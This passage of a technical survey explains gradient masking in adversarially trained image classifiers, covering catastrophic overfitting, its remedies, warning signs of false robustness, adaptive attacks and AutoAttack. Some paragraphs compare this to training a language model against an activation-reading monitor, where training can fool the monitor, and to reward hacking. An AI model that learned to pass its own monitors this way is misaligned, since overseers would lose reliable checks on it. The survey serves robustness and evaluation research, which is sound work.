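The high-level guided denoiser, a defence that had won a public competition against black-box attacks, passes each picture through a network trained to remove adversarial changes. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 75% under examples transferred from the undefended classifier, but ordinary PGD on the complete system reduced it to 0%. Its obscurity to the transferred examples, the difference between these two accuracies, was therefore 75 points. The denoiser's gradients worked, but the designers' test missed the adversarial examples because it never used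 those gradients. Obscurity is thus broader than gradient masking, since it can be large even when nothing is wrong with the model's gradients.

Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA on a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, to check whether it had learned to mask its gradients even though nothing in its design hid them. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of pictures fooled it under SPSA but not under PGD. This is evidence that PGD was finding nearly all the adversarial examples. But the 0.2% is only a lower bound on what PGD missed, because both attacks could have missed the same examples, and Uesato and colleagues call the result "far from conclusive".

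## Defences that learned to hide the gradient during training

A network can learn to mask its gradient without a component built to hide it. Training against a weak attack can be enough, because a misleading gradient makes the attack fail just as real robustness does.

This learned masking is closer than designed masking to what might happen when a developer trains a language model against an internal monitor. In both cases the developer starts with an ordinary model, adds only a test, and rewards the model for passing it. Both tests also depend on the model being trained, because FGSM gets its direction from the network's gradient and a probe reads the language model's activations. Training can therefore improve the test result by changing that gradient or those activations.

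### Two models that pass the same test

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the problem to the training objective. With FGSM as the attack, adversarial training minimises

E[ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

where x_FGSM is the picture that the single step produces. If the network is flexible enough, two very different models can minimise this quantity. One is the robust model that the developer wants, on which no permitted change produces a high loss. The other is a model for which

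L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

so that the loss is low where the attack lands and much higher elsewhere within the limit. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum.

A one-dimensional example shows how training can end up there. Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere from −1 to 1. Model A has a loss of 0.1 everywhere in that range. Model B has a loss of 5 at −1, about 0.05 at 0 and 0.05 at +1, and at 0 its loss slopes very slightly upward to the right. FGSM uses only the sign of that slope, so it moves the input to +1, where model B's loss is 0.05. Model A's loss under FGSM is 0.1, so training favours model B, although model B's worst loss is 50 times model A's. In the terms of the previous section, model B has an obscurity of 4.95 to FGSM and model A has none.

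Choosing model B lowers the training loss only a little here, because model A is nearly perfect. Real robust networks are much worse. In tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, even a classifier trained with ten-step PGD misclassified about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. For a network like that, weakening the attack could lower the training loss a great deal.

Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. They say the masking arises because the same parameters determine both the loss that training minimises and the strength of the attack that is supposed to maximise that loss.

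### The random-step attack

Tramèr and colleagues found the degenerate minimum in a network that others had already published as a success. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had adversarially trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The trained network's top-1 error (the share of pictures whose highest-scoring label is wrong) was 22.0% on unaltered pictures and only 26.6% under this attack at ε = 16/256. The same attack raised an ordinary Inception v3's error to 69.6%.

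To test whether the gradient was misleading, Tramèr and colleagues moved each picture a short way at random before computing it:

x′ = x + α · r

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

Here r is randomly +1 or −1 for each pixel value, and α is half of ε. The formula shows the FGSM version, but the version for Inception v3 steps towards the least likely label instead. The attack still needs only one gradient calculation. On model B, the random step moves the input to −0.5 or +0.5. If the loss at −0.5 rises towards the left, the gradient step reaches −1, where the loss is 5. The attack misses that point from +0.5, so it succeeds about half the time.

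The random step raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%.

| Top-1 error on ImageNet, ε = 16/256 | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

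A random step helps against ordinary networks too, so masking does not account for the whole increase. But the increase was about 10 points for the ordinary Inception v3 and 38 for the adversarially trained one. Against the adversarially trained network, the random-step attack even beat an attack that computes the gradient twice. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradient close to each picture had become less useful than a random direction. The effect was milder in the larger Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps still worked better than the random-step attack.

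They also measured the loss that the one-step attack reached as a share of the highest loss that an iterative attack could find. This approximation ratio averaged 19% for the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. Unlike with defensive distillation, the gradient had not vanished. Its average size was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, so a check for tiny gradients would not have detected the masking.

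Tramèr and colleagues found evidence that adversarial training had weakened the one-step attack itself, rather than just teaching the network to recognise the changes that the attack makes. They transferred attacks to Inception v4, a network with no adversarial training. One-step examples built on the ordinary Inception v3 gave it an error of 39.2%, while those built on the adversarially trained Inception v3 gave it only 31.1%.

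Training against the random-step attack did not solve the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier this way, its accuracy was over 90% under the random-step attack but only 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Tramèr and colleagues examined finished networks. Later researchers tracked robustness during training and found that it can disappear suddenly. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. A network in one-step adversarial training gains some robustness, then loses nearly all of it within about an epoch (one pass through the training images). Overfitting usually means doing well on training data and badly on new data, but here accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images too. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) describes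 it as overfitting to the weaker, one-step attack used in training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a clear case of gradient masking while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0%. A developer who watched only the FGSM figure would have thought that robustness had doubled. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so for more than 20 epochs FGSM training had produced real robustness and the FGSM test had measured it almost correctly.

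After the collapse, the network resists FGSM only at certain step sizes. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli applied different fractions of the FGSM step to a collapsed network and found that about 20% of the full length did the most damage. Longer steps did less because the network had formed a new region of correct answers around the point where the full step lands. In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM fell sharply for steps of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and note that accuracy under FGSM can even exceed accuracy on unaltered pictures, which means the attack is making the pictures easier to classify.

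Testing with a shorter FGSM step does not always reveal the problem. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed training just before a collapse and tested the network batch by batch (a batch is the group of pictures used for one update of the weights). As PGD accuracy fell to zero, FGSM steps of every length they tried became less effective. Short steps became effective again only after the new region had formed.

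The form of the masking also depends on the attack used in training. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained another network against a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest boundary between categories and moves each picture just past it. Accuracy against PGD again fell to zero, but over roughly 30 epochs, and no new region appeared around the attacked pictures. Longer steps still did more damage than short ones, but the network had changed so that DeepFool chose steps that were too short. FGSM cannot fail in this way because its step length is fixed.

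### Why the gradient stops being useful

FGSM relies on the gradient keeping its direction throughout the permitted region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly it does so with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

E[ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

where η is a random change within the limit. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the cat-and-dog classifier, the loss gradient for a cat picture is always a positive multiple of (−3, 2), so the alignment is exactly 1. In the ResNet-18 run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch in which PGD accuracy collapsed. The gradient at a picture then said almost nothing about the gradient a short distance away.

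To see how training can cause this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for the same collapse in a network small enough to inspect. It had a single layer of four filters, which are small grids of weights applied at every position in the picture. Only the positive parts of each filter's output reach the next stage, so the gradient flows back only through those positions. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. When the researchers set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

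For a network with one filter, the alignment at a picture depends on how far the active positions overlap before and after the random change. If all positions have equal weight, it is

cos = (positions active both times) / √(positions active before × positions active after)

Suppose the filter is active at 10 of 1,000 positions on the original picture. After noise too faint to see is added, it is active at 500 positions, including 5 of the original 10. The alignment is then 5/√(10 × 500), or about 0.07. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this pattern in the edge-detecting filter, which was mostly inactive on the original picture but active at nearly half of the positions once noise was added. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

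Their analysis also helps explain why the collapse comes late. In very wide single-layer networks with random initial weights, alignment is at least 0.5, and in ResNet-18 it started at 0.85. FGSM is therefore a reasonably good attack at first, and it fails only after training has changed the network.

However, low alignment doesn't always mean that a network loses robustness. Sivashankar and Selvam trained a small five-layer network with FGSM at 16/255 in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2022). Its robustness kept rising after alignment had fallen considerably, declined later, and then recovered while alignment was almost zero. When they kept alignment high, robustness did not decline. They conclude that high alignment is probably sufficient to prevent a collapse but not necessary. Their network was much weaker than ResNet-18, so the result may not hold for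 larger networks.

### Whether training prefers the collapsed network

Gradient alignment describes how the attack fails, but it does not explain why training moves towards a network on which it fails. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) investigated this by causing the collapse on purpose. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 picture, a different one for each label, and used a number β to set how much the pattern changed each pixel. They trained networks on these pictures with FGSM at limits of 4/255 and 6/255, at which training on the original pictures does not collapse.

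When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the patterns and was about as robust as before. When β was much larger, the network could use the patterns and stay robust, because the attacker could not change the pixels enough to erase them. When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero, because patterns of that strength are enough to classify an unaltered picture but too weak to withstand an attack.

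Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also removed the patterns, or paired them with the wrong labels, to test what the networks had learned. Before the collapse, the FGSM-trained network used both the patterns and the pictures' original content. Afterwards it relied on the patterns alone, as a network with no adversarial training did. A PGD-trained network kept using both. The researchers conclude that the collapse is a shortcut, because once the attack fails, the network can use easy features that a working attack would have penalised. The experiment shows that such features can cause a collapse, but not that they cause every collapse on unmodified pictures.

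Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, presents evidence that collapse may not lower the training loss. Pan trained ResNet-18 with FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the attack at each point. Robust accuracy fell by 69–77% along this line, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. On this account, the randomness of training causes the weights to drift into the collapsed region, and the training loss does not push them back.

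If Pan is right, the one-dimensional example overstates the role of preference, because training could arrive at model B even if its training loss were the same as model A's. However, the FGSM loss did decrease at the collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network. Pan trained with label smoothing, which penalises very confident answers and may have hidden some of the gain from easier examples. On either account, the training loss cannot keep the network robust, because it is about as low, or lower, after the network has lost its robustness.

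### Stronger attacks during training

The most direct remedy is to train against an attack that is harder to weaken. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared several methods on CIFAR-10. They trained with each method five times without early stopping and tested the resulting models using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training method | Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy at ε = 16/255 |
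|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Ten-step PGD gave the best result at both limits. Two-step PGD was nearly as good at 8/255 but unreliable at 16/255, where its standard deviation of 14 points exceeded its average. So an attack that is strong enough for training at one limit can be too weak at another. The extra steps also slow training. Wong and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to train a CIFAR-10 classifier with FGSM and 69 minutes with seven-step PGD.

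Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point within the limit, which keeps computation low. With ε and the step size both at 8/255, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 44.01%, and a step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, the collapse returned. They suggested that the random start helps because it exposes the network to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing ten-step PGD to change every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, as FGSM does. Training with this less varied attack still produced a robust network. They argued that the random start works by making the average change smaller. According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, later work ruled out that explanation too, by preventing the collapse with larger changes. Researchers had no agreed explanation for why the random start often worked, and it failed abruptly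 outside the settings in which they had tuned it. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it worked up to ε = 9/255 and left 0% accuracy at 10/255.

Training against a weak attack can still make a network truly robust. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with random-start FGSM and calculated their robustness exactly with a verification program. No change within ε = 0.1 could fool the network on 96.8% of the test images, compared with 96.7% for PGD training. Masking cannot explain this result, because the calculation doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise found no collapse in plain FGSM training on ImageNet at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, although the random-start version did collapse at 6/255 in their run.

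### Penalising misaligned gradients

A developer can also keep the weak attack and train the network so that the attack continues to work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − gradient alignment)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A network whose gradient changes direction close to a picture now pays for it, even if FGSM finds no adversarial example there. GradAlign prevented the collapse at every limit they tested on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, although at such a large limit the network classified only 23% of unaltered pictures correctly. The penalty has to be large enough: at 16/255, some runs with a small λ still collapsed.

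A penalty on gradients might produce a new kind of masking, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign network's accuracy from 47.58% to 44.54%. The network trained with a random start lost a similar amount, so the researchers found no sign that GradAlign's advantage came from masking.

GradAlign made training take about three times as long as plain FGSM, which removed much of the speed advantage of a one-step attack. Newer methods are faster. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes one that adapts the shape of the attack to each image's gradient and takes 1.02 times as long as FGSM training. It prevented the collapse in every configuration tested at 8/255.

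### Stopping before the collapse

A developer can stop one-step training just before the collapse. Wong and colleagues did this by running PGD on a small batch of training pictures during training. For plain FGSM, stopping early raised final accuracy under PGD from 0% to 38.86%. But accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 71.14%, compared with 85.18% for the full run, because the network had not finished learning. At larger limits, one-step training with early stopping is also less robust than training with multi-step PGD. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.24% robust accuracy with a random start and early stopping, and 30.65% with ten-step PGD training.

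The method works only if the second test is strong enough to detect the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack broke the network. A developer who used the three-step version as an independent check would have seen good results on both tests. The check also has to run often, because the sharpest part of the collapse lasted only about 75 batches. The only reliable warning that Pan found was that the directions of the training attack and of PGD increasingly diverged over the 200 to 300 batches before it.

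Teymourian and colleagues detect such a change with less computation. Their measure, PertAlign, compares the directions of two gradients at the level of the pixels. Adversarial training already computes both gradients, one to build the attacked picture and the other to update the weights, so the measure adds almost no computation. In one run it began to fall at batch 3,775, while FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated only around batch 3,825. That was early enough for a developer to act, but only if they were checking during training.

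Pan's own remedy lets training continue by resetting the weights to their running average when accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In one run, the network recovered after the reset and finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. When the same run used a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and the network finished at 7.94%.

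The reset also needs a robust average to return to. It worked with a base method Pan designed for the purpose but failed with plain FGSM, whose average also drifts eventually. None of the four guarded CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but Pan calculates that four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. Pan also reports that in one collapsed run of the base method, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared. Pan knew of no statistic from the held-out images that would have revealed this.

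### Decoupling the attack from the network

Tramèr and colleagues regarded the network's influence over the attack as the source of the problem and proposed removing it. In their method, ensemble adversarial training, some of the adversarial examples come from other networks whose weights stay fixed. These examples often fool the new network too, so they are still useful for training, and changes to the new network's weights do not alter them. A developer could try a similar decoupling with a language model by running the monitor on a fixed copy.

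Tramèr and colleagues filled half of each batch with adversarial examples, choosing at random whether to build them on the network in training or on one of the fixed networks. They then tested the trained network with 20 attacks transferred from networks they had not used in training.

| Training of Inception v3 (ImageNet, ε = 16/256) | Error on unaltered pictures | Error under white-box one-step attack | Worst error under transferred attacks | Approximation ratio of the one-step attack |
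|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 19% |
| Adversarial, own examples only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 7% |
| Adversarial, with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 13% |
| Adversarial, with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 18% |

Decoupling reduced the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. It also reduced the masking. With three fixed networks, the approximation ratio returned almost to that of an ordinary network, and an attack with two gradient steps again did better than the random-step attack. The error under the white-box one-step attack rose from 26.6%, probably partly because the network saw fewer examples of this kind during training and became less robust to them. But the attack had also recovered much of its strength, so the earlier figure was not a fair measure of the network's robustness.

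The gain did not extend to strong white-box attacks. Under iterative attacks and the random-step attack, Tramèr and colleagues found error rates similar to those of the network trained only on its own examples, which had an error rate of 64.8% under the random-step attack. Decoupling had removed most of the benefit of weakening the one-step attack, but the fixed networks supplied only one-step examples, so the network could learn to resist those without resisting stronger attacks. Its gradients had become more informative, and an attacker with full access could still use them to fool it on most pictures.

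## How researchers learned to recognise false robustness

By 2018 researchers had broken many defences, but someone had to study each one and build an attack for it. Over the next four years they developed quicker ways to judge a published robustness figure. They listed signs that an attack is not working, wrote guidance on tailoring attacks, assembled a standard set of attacks, and found a way to test the attack itself.

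### Four warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed four results that point to gradient masking. A properly working gradient attack should produce none of them, so a designer can check for them without knowing what has gone wrong.

One sign of false robustness is that a one-step attack such as FGSM fools the model more often than an iterative attack such as PGD. An iterative attack can correct a bad start, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck where no small step raises the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere within the perturbation limit.

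Another warning sign is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack, since a white-box attacker can always run the black-box attack as well. The designers' own results for thermometer encoding showed this sign.

An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the classifier still labels some pictures correctly, the attack is failing to find changes that exist. In their 2020 study of adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues noticed a similar sign in the published evaluation of a defence built on generative models. The evaluation allowed changes of ε = 0.5 to MNIST digits, enough to turn every pixel of any digit the same mid-grey, but its attacks still did not reduce accuracy to zero.

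The remaining sign is that random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. Random changes are normally inefficient because their effects on different pixels mostly cancel out. In the earlier linear model with 3,072 inputs, following the gradient moves the score by about 4.8, while moving every pixel up or down at random typically moves it by only εm√n, or about 0.09, where m is the average weight and n the number of inputs. If random changes succeed, adversarial examples must be common and the gradient must be pointing the attack away from them.

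Athalye and colleagues found at least one of these signs in every gradient-masking defence they knew of, but acknowledged that the signs might not cover every case.

### Models that pass the checks

Each sign compares an attack with something it should beat, so a sign can show that the attack is weak. The absence of signs is much weaker evidence that the attack is strong. For example, if two attacks fail on the same images, neither will look worse than the other.

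*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) applied most of the checks to a range of CIFAR-10 classifiers. It used SPSA as the black-box attack and AutoAttack, a set of four stronger attacks, as the best available estimate of true robustness.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 unless stated | FGSM | PGD | PGD without a limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD at 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
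| Adversarial training with FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training with gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

The network with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, passes all three checks, because PGD beats both FGSM and the black-box attack, and the unlimited attack always succeeds. Yet the network has no robustness under AutoAttack. Feature Scatter, a published defence, nearly passes, since SPSA beats PGD by only half a point, but its accuracy under PGD is 28.5 points too high. Only Adversarial Interpolation, another published defence, clearly fails a check, because 4% of pictures survive an attack with no limit.

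The network trained with FGSM at 16/255 is a case of learned masking. If the designer uses PGD as the white-box attack, the network shows none of the signs, but the designer doesn't need them because PGD reduces accuracy to 0%. If the designer uses only FGSM, the black-box attack reveals the masking by reducing accuracy from 77% to 1%. Gomes therefore proposes a large gap in accuracy between one-step and stronger attacks as a further sign.

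Gomes also checks whether accuracy falls as the perturbation limit, ε, grows. When ε doubled to 16/255, Feature Scatter's accuracy under PGD fell only from 67.5% to 61.5%, while the accuracy of a network trained with Wong and colleagues' fast adversarial training fell from 49.5% to 15.5%. Gomes considers such checklists crude because most checks give a yes-or-no answer and don't measure how much masking there is.

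Designers still cite a passed checklist as evidence that a defence is robust. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a defence for networks whose units communicate in pulses. It lists five signs of obfuscated gradients and reports that the defence shows none of them. Passing these checks makes some familiar failures less likely, but the network with gradient clipping would have passed several of them.

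### Adaptive attacks and the thirteen defences

Athalye and colleagues argued that every evaluation should include an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of how it works. If the designer then changes the defence to stop that attack, the new version needs a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compared a final adaptive attack to a test set, which measures a model on data not used in its training.

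Designers took this advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To test whether the newer defences were robust, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They circumvented all thirteen, even though almost all had been evaluated with adaptive attacks.

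Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences using PGD, BPDA, averaging over random choices and black-box methods, all of which were already well known. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. Many designers had taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence and applied it to their own without working out what had to change. Tramèr's group contacted the designers, and all but one team replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

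Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, so their result does not show how often defences fail in general. But they did not choose defences for being easy to break, and they reported every one they selected. The study is strong evidence that designers can sincerely try to break their own defences with adaptive attacks that are still much too weak.

### k-Winners-Take-All

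One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), masks the gradient on purpose. An ordinary network passes each layer's outputs through an activation function, which usually sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. k-WTA instead keeps the k largest outputs of the layer and sets the others to zero.

Suppose a layer produces 0.90, 0.46, 0.45 and 0.10, and k is 2. The layer passes on 0.90, 0.46, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture lowers the second output to 0.45 and raises the third to 0.46, the layer passes on 0.90, 0, 0.46 and 0. Two of the values passed on have changed by 0.46, although no input to the activation function changed by more than 0.01. Over many layers, these jumps break the loss into small plateaus. The gradient correctly describes the slope of one plateau but doesn't show what happens beyond its edge.

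The designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a network with k-WTA alone, and 50.0% when they added adversarial training. They assumed that gradient attacks are always stronger than black-box attacks. The only black-box attack they tried was transfer from a separately trained copy of the network, which they described as the strongest kind. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can work quite differently inside if they start from different random weights. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

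The researchers began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps instead of the designers' 40. The loss rose and fell erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss along a random direction, it repeatedly stayed roughly level and then jumped, even though the input changed by only 0.1% in total.

The plots led Tramèr and colleagues to average over many plateaus. At each of 100 steps, they used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average slope of the loss around the picture, then changed the picture accordingly. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 0.16% with it. Adversarial training alone does far better than 0.16%, so adding k-WTA had ruined its protection. Thermometer encoding had also weakened adversarial training, but less severely.

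The attack needs about two million perturbations per picture, but making adversarial examples slower to compute does not make a defence more robust, as Athalye and colleagues had already argued.

### Consistent loss functions

An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even an optimiser that finds the highest possible loss may not produce a successful adversarial example. This problem is separate from gradient masking because it can occur even when the gradient is accurate.

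Their example is a defence from the paper "The Odds are Odd", which tries to detect adversarial examples and reject them. It takes the lead of the predicted category's logit over another category's logit, adds random noise to the picture, and measures how much of the lead disappears:

D = (lead without noise) − (average lead with noise)

The defence rejects the picture if D, the amount by which noise reduces the chosen category's lead, is too large for any other category. For an ordinary picture, noise might reduce a lead of 4 to 3.8, so D is 0.2. PGD with the cross-entropy loss makes the model as confident as possible in a wrong label. If that gives a lead of 20 and noise reduces it to 12, D is 8 and the defence rejects the picture. An attack that makes the smallest successful change produces a much smaller lead, but D can still be large. If the lead is only 0.1 and noise puts the other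 category ahead by 3, D is 3.1.

The attacker needs a wrong label that survives noise and has an ordinary lead over the other labels, but neither attack is designed to produce one. The designers tried combining PGD with averaging over the noise, which made the wrong label more stable, but the loss still rewarded extreme confidence. They reported that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

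Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They chose an unaltered picture x_t from another category and searched for an altered picture x′ whose logits z match it:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

A perfect match would give the altered picture, x′, the same label as a normal picture from the wrong category, with the same lead over other labels. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the altered pictures, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When the researchers also averaged the matching objective over random noise, the detector caught none of them, even though it mistakenly rejects some ordinary pictures.

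Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in this defence's published evaluation, partly because it reported little beyond detection rates. They discovered the flaw by working out what the detector measured. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent received a paper and its code and had to write an attack. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real defence implementations. Another, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of the real ones. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in those agents, so the figures show only what agents could do in early 2025.

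### AutoAttack

A good standard attack can catch many poor evaluations with little effort, even if no automatic attack can replace an adaptive one. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It has no settings for the user to tune, which removes a common cause of accidentally weak attacks.

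Two of AutoAttack's four attacks use Auto-PGD, an improved version of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make the attack fail. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and measures progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point found so far.

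One version of Auto-PGD uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 5, 2 and 0 and the first label correct, the value is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = −0.6. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this value unchanged but would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as happened with defensive distillation. The attack raises the value until it is positive, which means that another label has a higher logit than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

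The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes. It uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts the classifier as fooled on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of them and 0.03 points higher for the other. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For one MNIST defence, robust accuracy fell from the reported 64.25% to 0%. AutoAttack also gave lower figures than reported for all nine randomised models they tested, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

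The four attacks fail on different models, so they work better together than any one does alone. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD left 79.67% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the new loss. On a k-WTA network, whose designers had reported 52.4%, FAB did not fool the model on any picture. The two gradient attacks left 39.99% and 32.34%, Square Attack left 20.44%, and all four together left 18.5%. Square Attack is a black-box attack, and a black-box attack outperforming gradient attacks is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of masking. AutoAttack can therefore reveal masking as well as lower the accuracy estimate.

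An accuracy of 18.5% is still far above the 0.16% that remained after Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained k-WTA network. The two networks may not have been identical, but a designer who relied on AutoAttack alone would probably have thought k-WTA more robust than it was. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences rather than the strongest possible attack. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

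### Planting an adversarial example

The methods described so far search for adversarial examples that the original evaluation missed. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed checking whether the evaluation can find an adversarial example that is certain to exist. They compare this to rejecting a mathematical proof by pointing out a faulty step, without showing that the theorem is false.

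To run the test on a picture, a researcher first samples many altered versions of it, some well inside the permitted limit and others exactly on its boundary. The researcher runs them through every layer of the defended network except the last and records the resulting features, then trains a new last layer to give one label to the original picture and the inner samples, and another to the boundary samples. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every boundary sample is an adversarial example for the original picture. If it can't, the researcher skips that picture.

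The researcher then runs the designers' attack, unchanged, on this modified network. The attack passes the test if it finds adversarial examples for at least 95% of the pictures. The researcher also runs a random search with about as many queries. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the planted examples are too easy to find, and passing the test is only weak evidence that the attack works.

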